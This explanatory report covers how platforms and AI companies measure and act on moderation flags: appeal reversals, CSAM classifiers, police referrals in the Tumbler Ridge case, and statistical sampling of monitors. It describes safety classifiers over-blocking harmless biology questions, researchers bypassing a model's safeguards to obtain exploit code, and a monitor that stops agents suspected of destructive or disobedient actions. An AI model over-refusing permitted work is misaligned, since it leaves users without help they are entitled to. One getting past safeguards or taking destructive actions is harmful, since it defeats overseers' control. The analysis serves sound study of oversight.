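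Meta also reports its errors as a share of everything people post, which makes them look small. It wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on its two platforms in the third quarter of 2025. But users produced hundreds of billions of items in those three months, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives late in 2025.

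The other side of the trade is the harmful content that stays up. Meta measures it as prevalence, the estimated share of all content views that are views of violating posts. Violent and graphic content on Facebook changed the most:

| Period | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and the work to reduce mistakes |
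| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how staff label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence also rose in the second quarter of 2025, and Meta attributed that rise to the changes it had made to reduce mistakes. The downside Zuckerberg predicted was therefore real, but its size is harder to establish. In the first quarter, prevalence rose from six or seven views in 10,000 to about nine, partly because users shared more violent posts. The threefold rise over the whole table is a poor estimate of the downside because Meta changed how it labels samples midway through the period and planned to start using AI tools to measure prevalence in 2026.

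Most other kinds of harmful content stayed about as common as before. Bullying content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. A platform-wide average is a weak measure of the harm from bullying, because a few posts that hardly anyone else sees can do great harm to one person.

A better monitor can reduce both mistakes and misses. In the first half of 2026, Meta used large language models to find nudity and sexual content that its older systems had missed, and the prevalence of such content on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Average precision across all removals stayed around 91%. The result is encouraging, but Meta's summary doesn't break precision down by type of content, so nudity removals could have become less accurate.

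Meta's decision to wait for complaints about milder violations also produces selective enforcement. Of two identical insults, Meta removes the one that somebody reports. This differs from cross-check because Meta announced the rule and any user can file a report. Meta also lets users clear a first strike for a non-severe violation by completing a short course on the policy. When asked, nearly half of respondents said they hadn't known the rule they broke.

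### Why half of all appeals can succeed when few removals are wrong

Outside Meta's own reports, the best-known figures on moderation mistakes come from appeals. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish information about the accuracy of their automated moderation, give users reasons for their decisions, and hear appeals. Users can also take disputes to certified bodies outside the courts. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases they closed.

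An appeals body can reverse about half of the removals it reviews even when most removals are correct. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, each from a different user, and 9% of the removals are mistakes, which is roughly Facebook's figure. Then 90,000 users lost a harmless post and 910,000 lost one that broke a rule. If 10% of the first group appeal and only 1% of the second do, the appeals body receives 9,000 justified appeals and 9,100 unjustified ones. If it judged every case correctly, it would reverse 49.7% of the removals it reviewed.

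In general, if e is the share of decisions that are wrong and wronged users are k times as likely to appeal as the rest,

reversal rate = e × k ÷ (e × k + 1 − e).

A 50% reversal rate on appeal is compatible with an error rate of 50% if everyone is equally likely to appeal, or of 1% if wronged users are 99 times as likely to appeal as others. Nobody can calculate the error rate from the reversal rate without knowing how much more likely wronged users are to appeal.

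Out-of-court disputes are an even more unusual sample. Most users give up long before that stage, and the platform may already have corrected its most obvious mistakes in its own appeals process. The outside body may also interpret a rule differently from the platform, or decide for the user because the platform sent no evidence. Some of these effects raise the reversal rate and others lower it.

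A low number of appeals doesn't prove that a platform's decisions are accurate, because many people who lose a harmless post don't think it's worth arguing over. To find the overall error rate, someone has to recheck a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody appealed. Reversals correct individual cases and can help identify rules that produce many mistakes. But they can't show selective enforcement unless someone also compares how the platform treated different users who did the same thing.

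### What happens to a flagged image

The rule against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is less disputed than the rules in ordinary moderation. Almost nobody argues that platforms should tolerate any of it, and possessing it is a crime in most countries. A false flag is unusually serious because it can send an innocent person's private pictures to the police.

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes how software compares images uploaded to ChatGPT with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a technique called hash matching. A classifier looks for CSAM that nobody has catalogued yet, and trained staff review what it flags. If an image is CSAM, OpenAI bans the account and reports the upload to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. NCMEC reviews the report and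 passes it to a law enforcement agency, which decides whether to investigate.

When OpenAI described this process in 2025, it used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, for new images. In November 2026 it released its own classifier, free to approved organizations. It also published a model card, a document describing how a model works and how well it performs (OpenAI, 2026). In *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), ROOST, which makes free safety software and helped distribute the classifier, describes the card as the first for any CSAM classifier.

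OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the new tool would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would then be about twice as likely to show abuse. This is a real improvement for reviewers, but they can't work out how many flags are false from that ratio alone. If 10% of the old tool's flags were correct, about 19% of the new tool's would be, and if 40% were correct, about 77% would be.

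Three companies that tried the classifier early reported figures that measure different things. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, which is close to a precision figure, but only for the highest-scoring flags. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a share that also depends on the company's reviewers and ban policy. SafetyKit reported a 90% detection rate for cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children.

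Anyone who adopts the classifier will have to measure its precision again. ROOST, citing the model card, notes that precision on real traffic can be very different from precision on a prepared test set. Much of the difference arises because abusive images are rare among ordinary uploads.

The classifier also protects some children less well than others. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that it flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images in the test set whose subjects were tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Its miss rate for images of Black children was therefore 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups. If the same gap exists on real traffic, fair-minded reviewers can't close it, because the missed images never reach them.

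This inequality arises before any person is involved, whereas in the earlier example of the English and Portuguese queues it came from the reviewers. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that other companies' classifiers have similar gaps, but those companies publish no model cards, so nobody outside can check. The researchers credit OpenAI for disclosing the problem and say it should now be expected to investigate the cause and show improvement.

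### More reports than police can investigate

Most reports to child-safety hotlines come from a handful of companies. Meta's quarterly figures for 2025 add up to at least 8.3 million reports to NCMEC from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The AI video company Runway sent 516, after its staff manually reviewed every flag, according to Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety*. Thousands of other registered companies report too little or nothing, ROOST says, so an offender's chance of coming to police attention depends heavily on which service they use.

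Report counts are a poor measure of abuse. Several reports can concern the same user or the same image, as OpenAI notes alongside its figures for early 2025, and one report can contain many images. Counts can also change because a company changes how it files reports. In 2024, at NCMEC's suggestion, Meta began to group copies of viral content. If users share the same image 100 times in a day, Meta now files one report instead of 100, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). NCMEC and the police still receive the same information and can read it faster.

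The hardest part of handling the reports is sorting them. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed people at platforms, NCMEC and police agencies for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a Stanford study. Police officers told them that they had too many reports to investigate and often couldn't tell which to open first. Investigating one report might uncover ongoing abuse of a child, while another that looked the same would lead to nothing. Many reports lacked basic facts about the suspect or didn't indicate that an image was a widely shared meme.

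American investigators may also need a warrant to open a reported file if nobody at the company has looked at it. Automatic reporting without human review therefore saves the platform time but may take up a lot of police time.

Amazon's reports in 2025 show that a large number of tips can be of little use. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports that year, and Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had scanned data it collected for training AI models. Amazon said that it had deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold and that this produced many false positives. NCMEC said it couldn't act on the reports because Amazon didn't disclose where the material came from.

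Amazon's incentives resembled those of the banks that report every transaction. But a more accurate scanner would not have solved the whole problem, because precision measures only whether flagged images actually show abuse. A report can correctly identify an abuse image and still give investigators no suspect, victim or place to start.

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 206,000 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and judged that about 48% of them did not concern a crime under German law. A company can correctly report an image that breaks its rules or American law but not German law, so opponents of mass scanning oversimplify when they treat this figure as an error rate. Still, the German police received almost 100,000 reports about lawful conduct that year, some of them presumably with people's private photos or messages attached.

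These reports are still very informative. If one upload in 100,000 were criminal and 52% of reports concerned crimes, a reported upload would be 52,000 times as likely to be criminal as a random one (a lift of 52,000). Police struggle with the volume, because they receive about 560 reports a day, of which some 290 concern crimes. Even with perfect monitors, they would still have those 290 and would have to work out which children are in danger now.

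All this is good evidence of overload, but not that police pursue some suspects and spare others for the same offense, though they could easily do so. To show that, researchers would need to compare tips of similar strength and seriousness and find that the suspect's identity, or the district that received the tip, predicted whether police investigated.

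## What AI companies do with flagged users and agents

Reporting someone to the police is the most drastic way an AI company can respond to a flag, and one of the rarest. Most flags on chatbots and agents have milder consequences, such as an answer from a different model. Companies let software handle these cases and involve people when more is at stake.

| Response | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
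| Switch to a weaker model | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes a flagged question to an older model | Classifier |
| Refuse | The same model returns a refusal to a developer who has not set up a fallback | Classifier |
| Warn | OpenAI alerts a developer that an agent may have gone astray | Monitor, then the developer |
| Stop | OpenAI ends an agent's conversation | Monitor |
| Ban | OpenAI closes a ChatGPT account for violent content | Staff, after an automated flag |
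| Report to police | OpenAI refers a user it considers dangerous | Staff |

### Questions that go to an older model

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. Classifiers checked whether requests involved cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. It said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously, accepting some false flags, so that it could release the model quickly and safely.

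Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally launched the model with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries, because misuse could be catastrophic and dangerous research often looks like ordinary research. For example, scientists who develop a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

A small independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, measured how often Fable 5 blocked harmless questions. The tester gave the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The blocked questions were 11 from virology, nine from college chemistry, eight from college medicine and all 15 from high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. Fable 5 blocked none of the 60 questions in mathematics,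 philosophy, econometrics and computer security.

The overall false-positive rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. The high-school biology result is more informative. All 15 questions were blocked, so the true rate is unlikely to be below about 80%, although the tester used the first 15 questions in the file instead of a random sample. The lower rate for virology could be due to chance.

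Security questions passed, probably because they asked about concepts, while the classifier looks for practical work such as writing attack code. On practical tasks, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers sent so much of the work to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's system card, which reports the model's safety tests. Outside testers had trouble evaluating Fable 5 for the same reason. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a 100% fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark.

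### Less than 5% overall, nearly everything in biology

The overall flag rate is an average of the rates in each field, weighted by each field's share of sessions, so a field with few sessions barely affects it. The shares and rates below are invented, but they show how the overall rate can be under 5% even when the rate for some users is very high.

| Field | Sessions | Flag rate | Flagged sessions |
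|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2,000 | 95% | 1,900 |
| Security | 3,000 | 60% | 1,800 |
| Everything else | 95,000 | 0.5% | 475 |
| Total | 100,000 | 4.2% | 4,175 |

An overall flag rate of 4.2% allows a lift of up to 24. Among biology sessions, the lift cannot exceed 1.05, so Anthropic learns almost nothing about a biologist from a flag except that they asked about biology. A field's flag rate can be as high as the overall rate divided by the field's share of sessions. If biology makes up less than 4.2% of sessions, the monitor could flag every one of them and still have an overall rate of 4.2%.

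Anthropic published a similar average for another safeguard, which limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the company's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations made up 0.1% of customers and each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send more than average, which would lower that share.

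Unlike the biology fallback, these limits were hidden from users. The model would give them less effective help, and researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic apologized within days and made flagged requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, according to Willison. Users can't report false flags they never see, so the company is less likely to notice its mistakes.

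### One bypass and a stricter classifier

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to the new models. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

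Anthropic plays down the danger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It found that much weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic has an interest in making the bypass look minor. But if its account is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new and still took its best model off the market for more than two weeks, while the extra false flags mostly inconvenienced programmers. That would give Anthropic a reason to flag more. The banks Takáts describes had the same reason, because regulators fined them for missing launderers but not for filing needless reports.

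### Narrower classifiers

In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier. It revised the rules for what the classifier should catch, described harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments and generated new training data from the revised rules. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results and help students with biology, but it still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

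In the invented table above, an 85% cut would lower the flag rate in biology from 95% to about 14%, while the overall rate would fall only from 4.2% to 2.6%. If the classifier still catches as many dangerous requests as before, a flagged biology request is nearly seven times as likely to be dangerous. Anthropic verified that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research (research that could be used for good or harm). That is encouraging, but we can't tell from it how many dangerous requests the change lets through.

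The next version, Fable 5.1, brought a similar change in security. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding agent could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the security classifiers. Interventions fell partly because Anthropic now allowed the model to look for vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. The announcement also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives. But interventions can fall even if the classifier is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, because requests that the company decides to permit no longer count as violations.

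Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, still routes many security and biology queries to less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers for Fable 5 and 5.1 also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Users can turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic charges for some requests blocked before the model begins to answer, including those its biology classifier stops, so harmless users can pay for requests that were blocked by mistake. It says its false-positive rates are lowest in the categories where it does this.

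### Vetting people as well as requests

A hospital's security team and a criminal could send the same request to test whether the hospital's network can be broken into. Even a better classifier can't tell them apart if it sees only the request. Anthropic therefore considers who the user is, through its Cyber Verification Program. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work" and offers approved users three levels of wider access.

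| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

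Vetting works by changing the base rate. Suppose one in 1,000 anonymous users who ask for a working exploit is malicious, compared with one in 100,000 among approved teams, and a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false flag. At that ratio, Anthropic should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being malicious. It should therefore block the anonymous users (0.1%) and help the approved teams (0.001%), even though both make the same request.

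People now decide whom to admit instead of judging each flag, using published criteria. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists the evidence required for each tier. For instance, a testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognized accreditation. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show proof of recent work. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

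This is fairer than relying on a reviewer's hunch, but it favors people who can supply paperwork. Individuals can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. Red Team reviews are also taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, so some case-by-case judgment remains.

### Agents stopped in the middle of a task

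When a company flags an agent, the user may have done nothing wrong or even be the victim. OpenAI monitors its own internal agents and offers a related service to outside developers who build agents on its models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an agent is following the user's instructions when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation.

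According to OpenAI's documentation, such a flag means that the agent's actions need review, and it doesn't establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed. But the developer receives the error code "misalignment_policy_violation", and one who sees only that code could easily treat an unconfirmed suspicion as a finding.

The monitor acts before anyone has checked the flag. OpenAI then asks the developer to stop further actions, keep the records and show the error to whoever is responsible for the task, so that person can compare what the agent did with what they wanted. They may have little information to work with, because the alert gives at most a category of concern, and sometimes not even that. Developers generally can't resume a stopped conversation.

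A false flag can therefore leave a job half finished. Even a correct flag may come too late, because the monitor runs alongside the agent. The agent may have deleted files before the monitor flags the action, and stopping the conversation doesn't restore them. OpenAI tells developers to keep asking a person to approve important actions, but Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts showed that the person may well approve a dangerous one.

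Whether the monitor can stop an agent also depends on how the developer connects to OpenAI. In the newer of two interfaces, the monitor can stop a conversation if the developer uses features that let it recognize that the conversation is continuing. Without those features, the developer can only receive alerts. The monitor doesn't cover the older interface, Chat Completions, though other safety checks apply there. The monitor could therefore stop one agent but not another that made the same mistake.

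### The Tumbler Ridge case

In OpenAI's best-known case of a flagged user, its automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a 17-year-old in British Columbia in June 2025. Staff reviewed the account to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report it to the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote in a letter to Canada's minister for AI that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

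OpenAI confirmed that it had considered referring the user to police, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. About a dozen employees debated the referral after chats that described gun violence over several days, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*. One reported worry about frequent referrals was that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson PC, a law firm that has brought other suits against OpenAI.

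The user had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for recognizing people who return after a ban, but the company discovered this account only when her name became public after the attack. OpenAI had banned the only account its staff knew about, so they could not see what she wrote next.

On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home and five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, then killed herself. About two dozen others were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) and reports from other outlets made the flag public later that month.

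Families have since sued. A claim filed in British Columbia in March alleges that moderators saw an imminent risk of serious harm and that OpenAI's leaders declined to alert the police, according to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A complaint filed in April similarly alleges that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", that the safety team urged managers to notify the authorities, and that the leadership chose to deactivate the account instead (Michigan Public, 2026). The April suits also allege that ChatGPT played a crucial role in the attack. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes later suits.

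OpenAI agrees that it flagged, reviewed and banned the account without referring it. The families suing it allege that reviewers recognized an imminent danger and that their superiors overruled them. OpenAI says the review found no credible and imminent plan. Internal messages from June 2025 could settle what the staff concluded.

### A looser rule for calling the police

OpenAI has since changed its criteria. Under the version O'Leary describes, staff can refer a user when there may be a risk of imminent violence, even if the user hasn't discussed a target, a means and a time for an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in its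 automated systems.

Some of these changes predate the shooting. O'Leary wrote in late February that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months ago". A company that loosens its criteria can also apply them to accounts it has already banned, but O'Leary doesn't mention OpenAI doing this. If it had done so in time, it might have reconsidered this account before the attack.

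In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police. The company has hundreds of millions of users, so this is roughly one referral per million users, or fewer. To judge whether the new criteria are too loose or too strict, one would also need to know how many accounts the staff considered and what the police found.

Companies' published thresholds for reporting users or sharing their data are vague. In 2025, OpenAI said that a reviewer could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. When a government asks for a user's data, OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process, unless it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Meta's policy is much broader, and allows it to share information when it believes this is reasonably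 necessary to address fraud and other illegal activity, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. That wording permits Meta to report a user but doesn't require it to. None of these policies would let a user or a worried employee predict what the company will do about a particular conversation.

### Bad judgment or an impossible choice

One reading of Tumbler Ridge is that discretion failed. The monitor had flagged the account, and people had picked it out for close attention. If the reporting is right, it was unusual enough for about a dozen employees to debate it. They were free to call the police but didn't. If the lawsuits are also right, the people who knew the case best wanted to call them.

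The other reading is that no threshold could have separated this account from the others OpenAI flagged. Many people write about shootings out of anger, for fiction or from a fascination with violence, and almost none of them kill anyone. Suppose OpenAI banned 5,000 accounts a year for such content and one belonged to a future killer. Reporting all of them to the police would lead to visits to 4,999 people who were not going to attack anyone. If experts could narrow the 5,000 to 50 and still include the killer, most people would probably accept 49 needless visits for a chance to prevent a massacre.

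O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today suggests that the account could have been told apart from the rest. At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI makes more than 800 referrals a year, which it evidently considers manageable. But O'Leary wrote after the shooting, and warning signs look much clearer in hindsight.

Alternatively, the reviewers may have correctly followed a bad rule. If the old criteria required a target, a means and a time, a reviewer could have been worried about the user and still concluded that the account didn't qualify. In that case, improving the criteria might have helped, but using better judgment within them wouldn't have.

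OpenAI could publish figures that would help decide between these explanations: how many accounts its systems flagged for violence in 2025, how many its staff reviewed and banned, and how many they debated referring to police. OpenAI could easily have referred every account they debated if there were only 20, but the case for referring this one is much weaker if there were 20,000. It could also report how many of its recent referrals led police to a credible danger and, as far as it can find out, how many of the users it decided not to refer went on to hurt someone.

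The most direct test would be for OpenAI to give the original June 2025 chats to experienced reviewers who don't recognize the case, mixed with chats from several hundred other accounts it flagged for violence that year. The reviewers would then rank the accounts by danger. If they consistently put this account near the top, OpenAI had enough information to single it out. If they put it in the middle, any rule loose enough to catch it would also have sent the police to hundreds or thousands of harmless people.

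## How to measure whether a monitor still discriminates

Operators usually judge a monitor by the flags their staff have reviewed, because only those have verdicts. If the staff are good at choosing which flags to review, the reviewed flags contain far more violations than the rest, and the monitor looks much more precise than it is.

### Verdicts on a chosen few

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, described this difficulty using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant skips trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Researchers can therefore use its records to check an algorithm's decision to detain someone the judge released, but not its decision to release someone the judge detained. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same problem at a small-loan company that couldn't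 test a model that would have approved more applications, because it had repayment records only for those its loan officers had approved. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long known a related problem as verification bias, which arises when only the patients doctors select receive the definitive test.

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 cases and flags 80,000. Reviewers pick the 1,000 flagged cases that look worst to them and find 300 violations. That 30% rate describes only the cases they picked. The monitor's precision could be anywhere from 0.4%, if none of the other 79,000 flagged cases is a violation, to 99%, if all of them are. The reviews also provide no information about the 20,000 unflagged cases, where any missed violations would be.

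The operator of a monitor can open cases at random, which mainly takes up reviewers' time, whereas a judge can't release defendants at random to find out who absconds.

### Two random samples

The operator now draws 500 cases at random from all the flagged ones and 500 from the unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Random sample | 500 | 500 |
| Violations found | 10 | 5 |
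| Estimated violation rate | 2% | 1% |
| Estimated violations | 1,600 | 200 |

The estimated total is 1,800 violations, a base rate of 1.8%. The monitor's precision is 2%, not the 30% found among the cases reviewers picked. Its detection rate is 1,600 ÷ 1,800, or 89%. Its lift is 2% ÷ 1.8%, or 1.11, and the highest possible lift at this flag rate is 1.25. The cases reviewers picked were 15 times as likely to be violations as the average flagged case, so nearly all the discrimination came from the reviewers.

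The general formula weights each violation by how unlikely it was to enter the sample:

estimated violations = sum of 1 ÷ π over the violations found,

where π is the chance that the case had of being drawn. A flagged case had a chance of 500 in 80,000, so each violation found there stands for 160. An unflagged case had a chance of 500 in 20,000, so each one stands for 40. The total is 10 × 160 + 5 × 40 = 1,800. Without the weights, the operator would see 10 of 15 violations among the flagged cases and wrongly conclude that the detection rate is 67%.

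Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It requires every case to have a known chance of selection above zero. Nobody knows what chance the reviewers' 1,000 picks had, so those cases can't be used in the formula.

Reviewers found 15 violations in these 1,000 random reviews and 300 in the same number of chosen reviews. An operator can reasonably use most of its reviews on chosen cases and reserve a small share for random ones, much as OpenAI takes a random 5% sample of unflagged activity.

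### What five finds leave open

Five violations in a sample of 500 are consistent with a true rate of about 0.3% to 2.3% (a 95% confidence interval), or 65 to 460 missed violations. When the uncertainty about the flagged cases is included, the detection rate could be from about 73% to 96%, and the lift from 0.92 to 1.20. The operator therefore can't rule out that the monitor is no better than chance. To have an 80% chance of confirming a difference between 2% and 1%, the operator would need to review about 2,300 random cases from each group.

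Rare violations are much harder to measure. In this report's first example, the broad monitor missed 50 violations among 799,250 unflagged trajectories. A random sample of 500 unflagged trajectories would contain none of them 97% of the time. Finding none rules out only violation rates above about 0.6%, which would still allow roughly 4,800 misses. The monitor's true detection rate was 95%, but the sample could not rule out a rate as low as about 17%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) recommends planning for about 200 transcripts to estimate how common a violation is. That is reasonable for common violations, but at a rate of 1% an operator would expect to find only two.

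*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that samples risky or widely seen posts more heavily and then corrects for this with weights. In the example, the operator could draw 400 cases from the 2,000 unflagged ones with the highest scores and 100 from the other 18,000. This gives a more precise estimate if most misses score just below the threshold. But each violation found in the larger group would count as 180, so one unexpected find would change the estimate a lot.

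Reviewers' mistakes matter more when violations are rare. If reviewers wrongly call 1% of harmless cases violations, they will report about five violations in a sample of 500 that contains none. A second reviewer can quickly recheck the reported violations. Violations that the first reviewer missed are harder to catch, because finding them means rereading the rest of the sample.

Complaints and appeals can narrow the range with little extra work. As discussed earlier, the reversal rate on appeals doesn't reveal the overall error rate. But *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that the number of reversals sets a minimum for the number of wrong removals. If a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, provided the reversals were correct. The platform has then missed a 3% error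 target unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes or favors.

Confirmed user reports likewise set a minimum number of misses. If users reported 400 violations among the 20,000 unflagged cases and reviewers confirmed them, the detection rate would be at most 1,600 ÷ 2,000, or 80%. These limits only cap how well a monitor could be performing, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that it is accurate. Agarwal and colleagues at Meta developed the method in theory and haven't tested it on real records.

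### High precision and low detection on Bluesky

The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation labels, so outsiders can check them. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) judged 1,000 posts that the company's moderation service had labelled in 2025 and another 1,000 drawn at random from all posts. They judged 83.7% of the labelled posts harmful. In the random sample, they judged 27 posts harmful. The service had labelled six of those 27, a detection rate of 22%, though with so few posts the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 42%.

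Bluesky's service has the opposite problem from the monitor in the example. It labelled only six of the random posts (0.6%), and all six were harmful, for a lift of about 37. A label is therefore strong evidence that a post is harmful, but most harmful posts don't get one. Software had caught six of the ten harmful posts of the kinds it usually labels, such as pornography. Staff had caught none of the 17 harmful posts of the kinds they label by hand, such as rude or threatening ones, which they usually see only after a complaint.

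The 83.7% figure also doesn't account for how common each category is. Singh and colleagues sampled about 111 posts from each of nine categories, although pornography made up about 70% of the labels. They agreed with every pornography label they checked, but with only 51% of the "rude" labels. Weighting each category by its number of labels raises overall precision to about 95%. The researchers may also have misjudged some of the "rude" posts, because they read replies without seeing the rest of the conversation.

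### Retraining on what reviewers chose

An operator may also train the next version of its monitor on reviewers' verdicts. In the earlier example of a chatbot company, reviewers suspended 500 English-speaking users and 100 Portuguese-speaking ones, although the two groups behaved alike. Training data drawn from those suspensions would contain five times as many English violations as Portuguese ones. If the new monitor then scored English conversations higher, and reviewers started with the highest scores, the next round of training data would be skewed even further toward English.

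*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this process for software that decides where to send police. Its model is an urn of red and black balls, with one color for each of two neighborhoods. Each day, someone draws a ball to decide where the officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn. The other neighborhood can't gain a ball that day.

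If an officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in one neighborhood and an 11% chance in the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second. If the chances are equal, the patrols settle at a random split that depends on the model's starting values, and more data never corrects it. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland using past crime records and estimates of drug use. Allocating patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent officers to the first area 57% of the time, but the model eventually sent them there every time. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

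The remedy is to give less weight to crimes discovered in places that police visit often. If officers spend 90% of their days in one neighborhood, the software should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. With this change, the simulated patrols settled near the correct split between the two neighborhoods.

Ensign and colleagues note that this is a version of Horvitz–Thompson weighting. It also works for the chatbot company if its reviewers pick cases at random within each language. They opened 10% of the English cases and 2% of the Portuguese ones, so each English suspension should count 10 times and each Portuguese one 50 times. This gives the correct estimate of 5,000 violations in each group.

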